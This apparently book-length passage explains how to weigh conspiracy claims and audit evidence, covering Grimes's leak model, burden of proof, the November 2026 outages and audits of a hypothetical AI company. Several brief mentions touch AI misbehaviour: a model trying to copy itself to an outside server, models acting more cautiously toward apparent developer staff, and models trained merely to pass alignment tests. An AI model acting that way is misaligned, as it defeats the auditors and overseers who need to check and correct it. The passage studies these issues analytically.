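Readers soon found a mistake in the part of the paper about groups that shrink as their members die. In its graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. A commenter compared this to dead patients coming back to life (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula for groups whose size changes. The results for groups of constant size, including those in the table above, did not change.

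Martin Robbins raised a more damaging objection in the same discussion, that three cases can't establish a general value for p, especially when one result is more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the corrected method to Covid-19 but reused the same p, so it adds no new evidence about how often people leak.

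Plots that nobody has discovered are also missing from the data. Imagine 1,000 secret plots, each with a 1% chance of exposure per year. About 96 will be exposed in the first ten years, typically after about five. Someone who knew only about a plot exposed in its fifth year and used Grimes's method would estimate a yearly rate of about 14%, far above the true 1%. Grimes accepts that exposed cases might bias his estimate, but thinks p is probably higher than his figure because even small plots such as Watergate came out quickly. Watergate was also exposed, however, so it is subject to the same bias. His generous head counts make his estimate too low, and nobody knows which error is larger. For example, he counted the NSA's entire staff as sharing the PRISM secret, and if only a tenth of them did, p would be about ten times higher.

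The formula also requires an estimate of the number of people who would have to know about the conspiracy. For a faked moon landing, Grimes used NASA's peak workforce of 411,000, though a believer could object that only a few hundred had to know. He replies that in science the deception would have to include everyone who works with the data, because otherwise honest colleagues would notice. This reply is strong for climate records, which thousands of outsiders can examine, but weak for test results that an AI company keeps to itself.

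In Grimes's model, a secret that tens of thousands of people must actively maintain for decades is very unlikely to last, unless his estimate of each person's yearly chance of exposing it is far too high. The model gives no reason to dismiss a claim that 20 employees have kept a secret for five years, because under his preferred estimate, the chance that it would have come out by now is about 0.04%.

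### Who has to prove what

Courts and regulators often have to decide before they know the truth. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient, and the standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. In a British or American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the person who sues only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show the regulator that it is safe and effective, so doubt counts against the company.

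Standards of proof differ because some mistakes are worse than others. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. In practice, courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt. When the two mistakes are equally bad, as they roughly are when two firms dispute a bill, the threshold is 50%. A regulator who thinks that approving a dangerous product is 20 times as bad as refusing a safe one should want to be more than 95% sure of its safety.

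The same evidence can justify different decisions. If there is a 70% chance that a company lied about a safety test, a civil court could order it to pay damages and a criminal court could still acquit it. The acquittal wouldn't show that the company told the truth.

People often put the burden of proof on the conspiracy theorist, which is fair when the theorist wants to name culprits or have them punished. But that doesn't oblige anyone to believe the institution, because the official account is also a claim. A reader who has no decision to make can treat both as unproven.

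The burden of proof sometimes shifts during a case. Under British discrimination law, an employee has to present facts from which a court could conclude that the employer discriminated. The employer must then prove that it did not. When one side has destroyed relevant records, courts in many countries may also assume that the records would have hurt that side's case. The reasoning is that a party who alone holds the evidence could otherwise win by hiding it, and can usually produce it more easily than anyone else.

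Shifting the burden of proof to the accused is fair only if the accuser has first offered some evidence. Otherwise, anyone could force a company to open its files by making up a charge. The accuser must also ask for something an innocent party could provide. An AI company can't prove that none of its staff has ever misused a model, but it can produce the access log for a particular week. An accuser who has already decided that any such log would be forged can't reasonably ask for the burden to shift, because no evidence would satisfy the demand.

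### Two sayings about evidence

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the saying "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". It is true if "extraordinary" means very improbable beforehand. To reach even 50%, a claim with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 needs evidence that is about 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. But four independent and fairly ordinary findings, each ten times as likely if the claim is true, would be enough.

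Even a single ordinary piece of evidence can sometimes be enough to make a very improbable claim believable. The chance that a particular number wins a lottery might be 1 in 10 million, yet people rightly believe the newspaper that prints the result. Suppose the paper gets the number wrong once in 1,000 draws. The chance that a wrong report would give this particular number is only about 1 in 10 million, so the report is about 10 billion times as likely if the number won as if it didn't. The probability that the number won is then about 99.9%.

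The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence does harm when people use "extraordinary" to mean shocking. It is shocking for a company to hide a bad test result, but not improbable, so ordinary evidence should be enough to convince a reader that it happened. Mass surveillance of internet users by the US government also sounded extraordinary to many people before Snowden's disclosures.

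The other saying, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is wrong whenever the evidence would probably have turned up if the claim were true. Boudry applies this to the theory that explosives brought down the Twin Towers. Demolition experts say that preparing a large building takes weeks or months, and dozens or even hundreds of people would have had to help. Thousands of motivated people have searched, but no participant has confessed and no document describing the preparations has appeared, which counts heavily against the theory.

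Grimes's formula shows how much the size of a plot matters. Suppose a reader gives a theory a 10% chance of being true, and 25 years then pass without a leak. With p at 4 in a million, the reader should now give the theory about a 9% chance if the plot needed 1,000 people, and about 1 in 34,000 if it needed 100,000. The saying is nearly right about a small group's secret, or about any secret in its first weeks, but badly wrong about an old secret kept by a huge group.

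### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, seven large organisations had serious technical failures, and social media filled with jokes and conspiracy theories about them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, collects the official explanations.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
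|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | A failure during a server upgrade, which it traced to a "latent defect" in a network fix |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | United Airlines | A system outage |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | A technical issue |
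| November 17 | National Security Agency | Went offline during "scheduled routine maintenance" |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that AI and AI agents had not caused its outage. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, indirectly linked the NSA's outage to AI. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. Clayton said some systems, including some at the NSA, had not come back up after being patched.

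Clayton's statement and the NSA's can both be true, since technicians often install patches during scheduled maintenance, but "routine" makes an urgent repair sound more ordinary than it was. Clayton's statement is more informative because he admits an awkward fact, though it covers only one of the seven failures.

At least three explanations fit what the public knew by late November. The failures may have had separate causes and happened close together by chance. Hurried patching may have caused several of them without any secret plan. Or attackers may have coordinated them, which would be a conspiracy in the neutral sense, whether or not the victims knew.

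How surprising the cluster is depends on how often such failures normally happen. If newsworthy outages occur independently at an average of one a week, a week with seven or more should happen about once every 230 years. If the average is three a week, such a week is more likely than not in any given year. The average also depends on what journalists count. Trouble signing in to Marriott's website might not have made national news a month earlier, but after flights were grounded, journalists added it to a list of outages. Outages may also be less independent than this calculation assumes, because many organisations use the same software.

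Keeley's argument counts against a cover-up by all the victims, because Apple, Microsoft, a bank, an airline and two government agencies would each have had to invent a different technical fault and trust the others to stay quiet. The argument counts much less against an attack that the victims failed to notice, since they would then be mistaken rather than lying. The lack of leaks so early on is almost no further evidence against a cover-up. At Grimes's preferred leak rate per person, even a secret shared by 100,000 people would have had only about a 1% chance of coming out in the first two weeks.

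Grantham-Philips and colleagues also describe a real cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system. An anonymous source told them about it, and the New York Times had reported it first. Hackers are active every month, so the attack would support a link only if investigators found the same intruders in one of the systems that failed.

The organisations' internal records could show which explanation is right. If patching was the common cause, the affected systems should have received security updates shortly before they failed, and similar systems that hadn't yet received them should have kept working. The timing already rules out some versions of the patching explanation. US authorities issued an urgent warning about a flaw in Java on November 17, so a rush to respond to it can't explain Microsoft's failure six days earlier. Microsoft began installing its defective fix in the summer, before October's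 alert about PHP, and has not said what the fix was for.

A coordinated attack should have left the same traces in the logs of two or more victims, such as malicious code, a stolen password or an outside server. Separate accidents should show unrelated defects that entered each system on different dates. Reproducing a failure by reinstalling the faulty update on a test machine would strongly favour an accident, although engineers would still need to check who wrote the update. The update's change records would also show whether an AI agent had made it, which would test Microsoft's denial.

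A statement that there is "no evidence of a link" means little until someone says who compared these records. Only the organisations hold them, and the failures stranded passengers and delayed payments, so it is reasonable to expect each organisation to publish a dated account of its fault and let an outside investigator see the logs. Nobody has produced evidence of a coordinated attack, and for now separate faults are the best explanation for most of the failures. At the NSA, the probable cause is patching.

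## How an audit reaches its conclusion

In an audit, an independent auditor checks an institution's claims against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The report also summarises the auditor's work so that readers can judge how thorough it was. Accountants developed the method for company accounts and now also use it for environmental reports and compliance with laws. The rules for this wider work are in an international standard, adopted in Malaysia as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022).

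Suppose an AI company says its software recorded every session in which staff used an unreleased model between July and September, and flagged 6,000 as suspicious. It also says a trained reviewer examined each flagged session within 24 hours. The company hires an auditor to check these claims.

### Planning the audit

The auditor starts with criteria, the benchmarks for judging the claim. If a company says a reviewer "examined" a file, that could mean the reviewer opened it, read it to the end or wrote down a decision. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers of the report. Even reasonable criteria can give different answers. For example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolves, and another by repeat purchases. A company that can choose a lenient criterion may therefore pass an audit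 even when the auditor works honestly.

The scope determines which offices, dates and versions of the model the auditor examines. If the company leaves out the research team that tests its riskiest models, the report could be accurate but of little use. Under ISAE 3000, auditors should normally refuse the work if the client's limits would prevent them from reaching a conclusion. They may agree to narrow the terms later only for a good reason, and they can't ignore what they have already found.

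As in SB 53, an error is material if it could affect someone's decision. Its size is only one consideration under *AS 3105*, a rule from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Reviewing 200 sessions an hour late might not matter much, but failing to review one session in which the model tried to copy itself to an outside server would. In this audit, the auditor decides that missing either 5% of the flagged sessions or one dangerous session would be material.

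The auditor then considers where the claim is most likely to be false. Reviewers may have fallen behind at weekends or just before a product launch, or managers may have hidden something. *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the US financial regulator, warns auditors against concentrating on mistakes and overlooking how managers could commit or conceal fraud.

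### The audit risk model

To decide how thorough to be, auditors use a formula that Fieldguide, a maker of audit software, writes as:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* divides audit risk into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that a claim would be materially wrong if the company had no checks of its own. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks fail to prevent or correct the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it. The auditor can only estimate the first two, but can reduce detection risk by doing more work.

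Reviewing sessions is tedious and the staff are busy, so the auditor puts inherent risk at 0.8. Supervisors seem to catch about half of the problems, which makes control risk 0.5. If the auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5%, detection risk can be no higher than 0.125, which is 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5).

In 1,000 audits like this one, 800 claims would start out materially wrong and the companies would correct 400 of them. The auditor may miss at most 50 of the remaining 400, or one in eight. An auditor who doesn't test the supervisors' work has to assume they catch nothing, so control risk rises to 1 and detection risk may be at most 0.0625.

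The 5% target is a share of all audits, so the chance that a clean report is wrong can be higher. In these 1,000 audits, 600 claims are true when the auditor arrives, and the auditor wrongly passes 50 false ones. If every true claim passes, 50 of the 650 clean reports are wrong, or nearly 8%.

The formula is less useful against deception, because managers who want to deceive the auditor can often override the company's own checks. Control risk would then be 1 instead of 0.5, and an auditor who had planned for 0.5 would face an audit risk of 10%. The risk would be higher still if the auditor were worse at finding lies than at finding mistakes. ISAE 3000 treats these risks as matters of professional judgement that nobody can measure precisely, so the formula is best used to decide where more work is needed.

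### Which evidence to believe

Auditors generally trust evidence more if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if they obtained it themselves, or if it is an original document instead of a copy. These principles come from the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which also says that asking the company's staff is never enough by itself. For the claim about flagged sessions, the evidence might rank roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest.

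| Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | A reviewer says she examined every session | She may be mistaken or protecting her employer |
| Company summary | A monthly report lists no missed reviews | The company wrote it |
| Original records | The auditor reads the log entries | Someone may have deleted or changed entries |
| Direct observation | The auditor watches reviewers for a day | People may work more carefully when watched |
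| Repeating the work | The auditor runs the flagging software again on stored sessions | The company may not have stored every session |
| Outside confirmation | The company's cloud provider tells the auditor how much computing it used | The provider doesn't know what the reviewers did |

How the evidence ranks depends on the question. The cloud provider's answer is excellent evidence about unrecorded use of the model, but it doesn't show whether anyone read the flagged sessions. Adding more weak evidence doesn't help much either, so interviews with ten reviewers who all say they did their jobs are still weak evidence that they did.

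If two sources disagree, the auditor has to find out why. Suppose the provider's figures show 10% more computing than the company's records account for. The company may have used the extra computing for something harmless, or staff may have run the model without recording it.

The auditor also asks managers to confirm in writing that they have handed over all relevant information. This letter is also a self-report, but if the managers refuse to sign it, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to reconsider the managers' integrity and how far to trust their other statements.

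Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 finding by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce that AI models also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with users who appeared to be AI company staff. An auditor who appears to work for a model's developer may therefore see better behaviour than customers do.

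Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of past use don't help people anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both to sample real use and to try to provoke failures.

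### What 59 clean sessions show

Rereading all 6,000 flagged sessions would take too long, so the auditor rereads a random sample. If reviewers missed 5% of the sessions, a randomly chosen session would have a 0.95 chance of being fine, and the chance that all n sessions in a sample are fine would be about 0.95^n. This is 5.1% for 58 sessions and 4.8% for 59, so 59 is the smallest sample for which a perfect result would be less than 5% likely.

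If all 59 sessions pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that reviewers missed fewer than 5% of the total. This means that if reviewers had missed 5% or more, a sample with no failures would turn up less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the claim is true. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* calls the risk that a sample supports a false claim the "risk of incorrect acceptance".

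The required sample size depends mostly on how low a rate of missed reviews the auditor wants to demonstrate. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 sampled items with no missed reviews, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. The total number of sessions hardly affects these figures, as long as it is large.

A small sample can also be unfair to a careful company. If reviewers missed only 1% of the sessions, an auditor who sampled 59 would still have a 45% chance of finding at least one miss. An auditor who decides beforehand to tolerate one miss needs a sample of 93.

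The calculation fails if the company picks the sessions. Even if reviewers missed 300 of the 6,000, the company could hand over 59 of the other 5,700, and every one would pass. Auditors sometimes pick suspicious items, which is a good way to find problems, but under AS 1105 they can't apply the results to the whole population.

The company can also influence a random sample by controlling the list the auditor draws it from. The *Thematic review* by the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, quotes the definition of a population as the entire set of data about which the auditor wants to draw conclusions. If the company left 500 sessions off the list, the auditor can't use the sample to draw conclusions about them. The auditor should therefore compare the list with independent records, such as the cloud provider's, before drawing the sample.

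Random sampling is also poor at finding a single rare event. If reviewers missed one dangerous session out of 6,000, a sample of 59 has about a 1% chance of including it. The auditor would need to check 5,700 sessions to have a 95% chance. Software might be able to check all 6,000, but if an engineer switched off the recording for one night, a dangerous session that night wouldn't be among them. The auditor would be more likely to discover it by looking for unexplained computing use or talking to the staff on duty.

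### The auditor's opinion

At the end, the auditor weighs the evidence for and against the claim and decides whether the errors are material, separately or together. The opinion can take four forms.

| Opinion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The claim is true in all material respects | Reviewers examined the flagged sessions on time |
| Qualified | The claim is true except for a stated problem | They did so except in the Dublin office |
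| Adverse | The claim as a whole is materially false | They missed a third of the sessions |
| Disclaimer | The auditor can't give an opinion | The company withheld the original logs |

A clean report usually means an unqualified opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* allows one only if the auditor has followed the board's standards. A qualified opinion on a company's accounts must include the word "except" or "exception", because the board considers phrases such as "subject to" too weak.

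Missing evidence can lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, depending on how much it matters. Under AS 3105, if the client itself seriously restricts the audit, the auditor should ordinarily give no opinion. Without this rule, a company could hide its worst records and still receive a report that was clean except for a brief note about them.

An auditor can also give an opinion on a prediction, such as a company's claim that its safeguards will withstand attacks next year. A clean opinion would mean only that today's evidence supports the company's analysis.

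### Reasonable and limited assurance

The assurance level is how much confidence an audit is designed to give in its conclusion. With reasonable assurance, the auditor does extensive work and states the conclusion positively, for example that reviewers examined the flagged sessions on time. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and says only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's accounting institute, ICPAK, explains how the same two levels apply to companies' sustainability reports.

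An auditor giving limited assurance may mostly interview staff and look for odd patterns in monthly totals, with little or no testing of the company's controls. ISAE 3000 requires the report to state that this gives "substantially lower" assurance. But an auditor who finds signs of a material error has to keep investigating until it is clear whether there is one.

Neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a fixed percentage of confidence. Limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial to just short of reasonable assurance, so readers need to look at the list of work the auditor did. Reasonable assurance still falls short of certainty, because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive.

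### How much a clean report should change belief

A clean report, like a lack of damaging news about a company, is reassuring only if a problem would probably have been discovered. Suppose an audit detects misconduct 80% of the time and honest companies always pass. If 100 honest companies and 100 guilty ones had audits, 120 would get clean reports, and 20 of those would be guilty. A clean report should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the chance of misconduct from 50% to about 17%.

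The result depends heavily on how good the audit is at detecting the misconduct.

| Chance that the audit detects misconduct | Probability of misconduct after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

One audit can belong in several rows of this table. It might detect careless record-keeping 80% of the time but deliberate concealment only 10%. If both seemed equally likely beforehand and the audit finds neither, the reader should be fairly confident that the company isn't careless, but almost as worried as before that it is hiding something.

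If an audit has an 80% chance of detecting an existing problem, a clean report lowers a 10% estimate that there is a problem to about 2%, but lowers a 90% estimate only to about 64%. Auditors rarely publish detection rates, so readers have to judge them from the scope and methods in the report. They also need to consider whether the auditor had a reason to overlook problems, such as depending on the company for future work.

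### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues adapted assurance levels to frontier AI companies in January 2026. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor can see and how much the reader still has to take on trust.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor still assumes | Readiness as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Already possible |
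| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with samples of training and testing logs, decision records and wider staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
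| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks, and well-studied cryptography is secure | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of tests, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 audit could show that no large training run had gone unreported. An AAL-4 audit should uncover even fairly small secret runs by a company determined to cheat, so it might be suitable for checking an agreement between the United States and China.

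Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the highest level of current practice. In late 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They usually tested a model's abilities at a single point in time and learned little about how the company made decisions. A few evaluators had more access, and Brundage and colleagues counted the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They also conceded that some other industries wouldn't call this level of work an audit.

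The two highest levels weren't yet feasible because they depend on tools and institutions that hardly existed. AAL-3 requires a reliable account of how a company uses its computing power, which is technically difficult to produce, and records that can prove how it trained each model. AAL-4 also requires logs that reveal tampering, tests of the chips themselves, and audit teams that don't depend on each other's work. The projected dates for both levels were based on the assumption that companies, governments and donors would soon invest heavily.

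Higher levels also cost more. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimated $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Audits at either of these levels can reveal mistakes but are much less likely to reveal deliberate deception, so a clean report should do little to reassure a reader who suspects fraud.

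More access helps only if auditors can make sense of what they receive. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because the auditor can't get anything done. He thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team.

### Why findings are narrow and expire

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the auditor might test a well-behaved public chatbot while staff use a riskier model internally. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm once engineers connect it to other software. A company that protects its customers' accounts well may leave the files that make up its models easy to steal.

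Findings about AI also go out of date faster than findings about financial accounts. An opinion on last year's accounts covers a period that has ended, but an AI company may change a model's instructions, filters or access to tools the day after the audit, even if the model itself stays the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

They propose that auditors state which version and settings each finding covers, and that the finding lapse when either changes significantly. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as company governance, once or twice a year. They would conduct another review after a new release or a serious incident, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour for changes.

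The AI industry hasn't agreed on which changes are large enough to require a new audit. If every small update required one, findings would expire too quickly to be useful, but if only new models did, a company could remove an important filter and keep its clean report.

### Whether AI companies' risk claims can be audited yet

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks talk of auditing AI safety is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, focuses mainly on the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. A company may report good scores on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as intended, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the model to pass them. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

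Cotra still considers verification valuable, but thinks it is more urgent for companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, scientists who gain less from rapid AI development could help set standards, and readers could judge whether an evaluator had been competent and tough enough.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that companies usually don't explain why their test results indicate safety. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* favours publishing reports that compile the evidence about risk, rather than companies' arguments that their systems are safe.

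The accountants' rules support much of Cotra's objection. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor normally can't accept a job without suitable criteria, and criteria that are too poor for reasonable assurance are also too poor for limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit.

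Proposals published before Cotra's post offer some answers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check what companies say and also choose their own tests and measures, which would produce some of the new evidence Cotra asks for. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include AI developers, describes reviews of whether a test measures what the company says it does. For example, a test of knowledge about dangerous microbes might show only that a model is good at general biology. A reviewer can find such a flaw without being able to say how dangerous the model is. The forum accepts that a lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

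An August 2026 article in Fortune argues that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would turn independent verification into a field of its own, attracting engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. That would help with the shortage of auditors, but it wouldn't by itself answer Cotra, since a law can create demand for audits before anyone knows what they should measure.

Auditors can start with the claims that are already precise enough to check. ISAE 3000 allows an audit of one part of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that part, provided the report doesn't imply that it covers the rest. An auditor could therefore check today whether staff reviewed flagged sessions within 24 hours, even though there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of the model. Cotra is right that an auditor can't yet give a meaningful clean opinion on that risk.

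Even when a company publishes its evidence, an auditor with inside access still has to check that it is genuine and complete. Readers can reanalyse the published test results, but they can't see results the company left out. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, and that secrecy and limited time will keep some evidence private.

Companies could word more of their claims so that auditors can check them. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and proposed that outside evaluators confirm the slowdown. An auditor can't do that until the companies agree on how to measure the pace of improvement. A promise to limit training to a stated amount of computing power each quarter would be much easier to check, although a company could keep it and still make rapid progress by finding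 more efficient methods.

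## Who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor

Even an auditor that knows how to test a claim can have reasons not to. In most industries, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it the next year.

Suppose a client pays an auditor $200,000 a year, and the auditor hopes to keep that client for five more years, worth $1 million in total. If reporting problems honestly carries a 60% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor $600,000 on average. If hiding the problems carries a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost $5 million in fines and lost business, the average cost is only $250,000. Honest reporting becomes cheaper if the chance of exposure rises above 12%, or if the client can't dismiss the auditor.

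Auditors can become more lenient as a group even if none of them makes this calculation, because companies that shop around will leave strict auditors for lenient ones. Consulting makes this worse, since an auditor who also sells advice has more income to lose and may have to judge systems that colleagues designed. Friendships can also sway auditors, including those who would refuse a bribe. AI companies can put further pressure on evaluators because they control access to their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. This can happen even if the evaluators take no money.

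### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these pressures comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could disqualify those that cheated, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that could cost 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

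*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings. The other 240 plants kept the old system, and the engineers checked a sample of them near the end of the experiment for comparison.

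Auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit under the old system, and about 5% under the reformed one. Many of the false readings under the old system were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the reformed system. This suggests that much of the false reporting was caused by the terms of the work rather than by a few crooked firms.

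The plants also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the reformed system was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the fall also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

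The researchers tested the four changes together and can't say how much each contributed, though they think the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Auditors could also still attract clients through a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned.

The experiment gives strong reason to worry that AI companies' auditors may report what the client wants, even if they are certified and work under formal rules. It is weaker evidence that the same reforms would work for AI. An engineer can measure a boiler's smoke again two weeks later, but nobody can check the risk of losing control of an AI model by repeating a measurement. Back-checkers could repeat only narrower tests, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Gujarat also had about 40 audit firms to assign, while few organisations can examine a frontier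 model in depth.

### Roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether a higher chance of a government audit would reduce theft in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. The people under audit neither chose nor paid the auditors. Before construction, 283 randomly chosen villages learned that auditors would definitely examine their project and read the results aloud at a village meeting. The rest faced the usual audit chance of about 4%.

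Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and checked local prices and wages. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% cut the missing share by about 8 percentage points.

Almost 20% of the spending was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors mostly found faulty procedures and rarely found proof of theft, which may explain why the threat of an audit didn't deter more theft. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, perhaps as a substitute for stealing. Olken separately tried inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending did not fall measurably. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason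 to watch.

Knowing that an audit is certain to happen would probably deter some misconduct at AI companies too, especially if the auditors published what they found. But Olken's engineers could dig up a road to see what the auditors had missed, and AI safety has no equivalent measurement. AI companies can also negotiate over what their auditors see, which the villages couldn't do.

### The reforms after Enron

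Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits before going bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the Houston office that handled the account. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators began examining the company. In 2002, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

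Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and made the partner in charge of an audit hand over to a colleague after five years. It also required directors who are independent of the company's managers to choose the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it. The European Union later limited how long a company can keep the same audit firm, generally to ten years. The company still pays the auditor under both systems.

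The act also created the PCAOB to inspect auditors' work. The board's main published measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the six largest firms, published by the board in August.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
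|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The combined rate for the first four, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% to 8% in a year. These rates probably exaggerate how common bad audits are, because inspectors mostly pick risky ones. The PCAOB (2026) also warns that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Results outside the largest firms are worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

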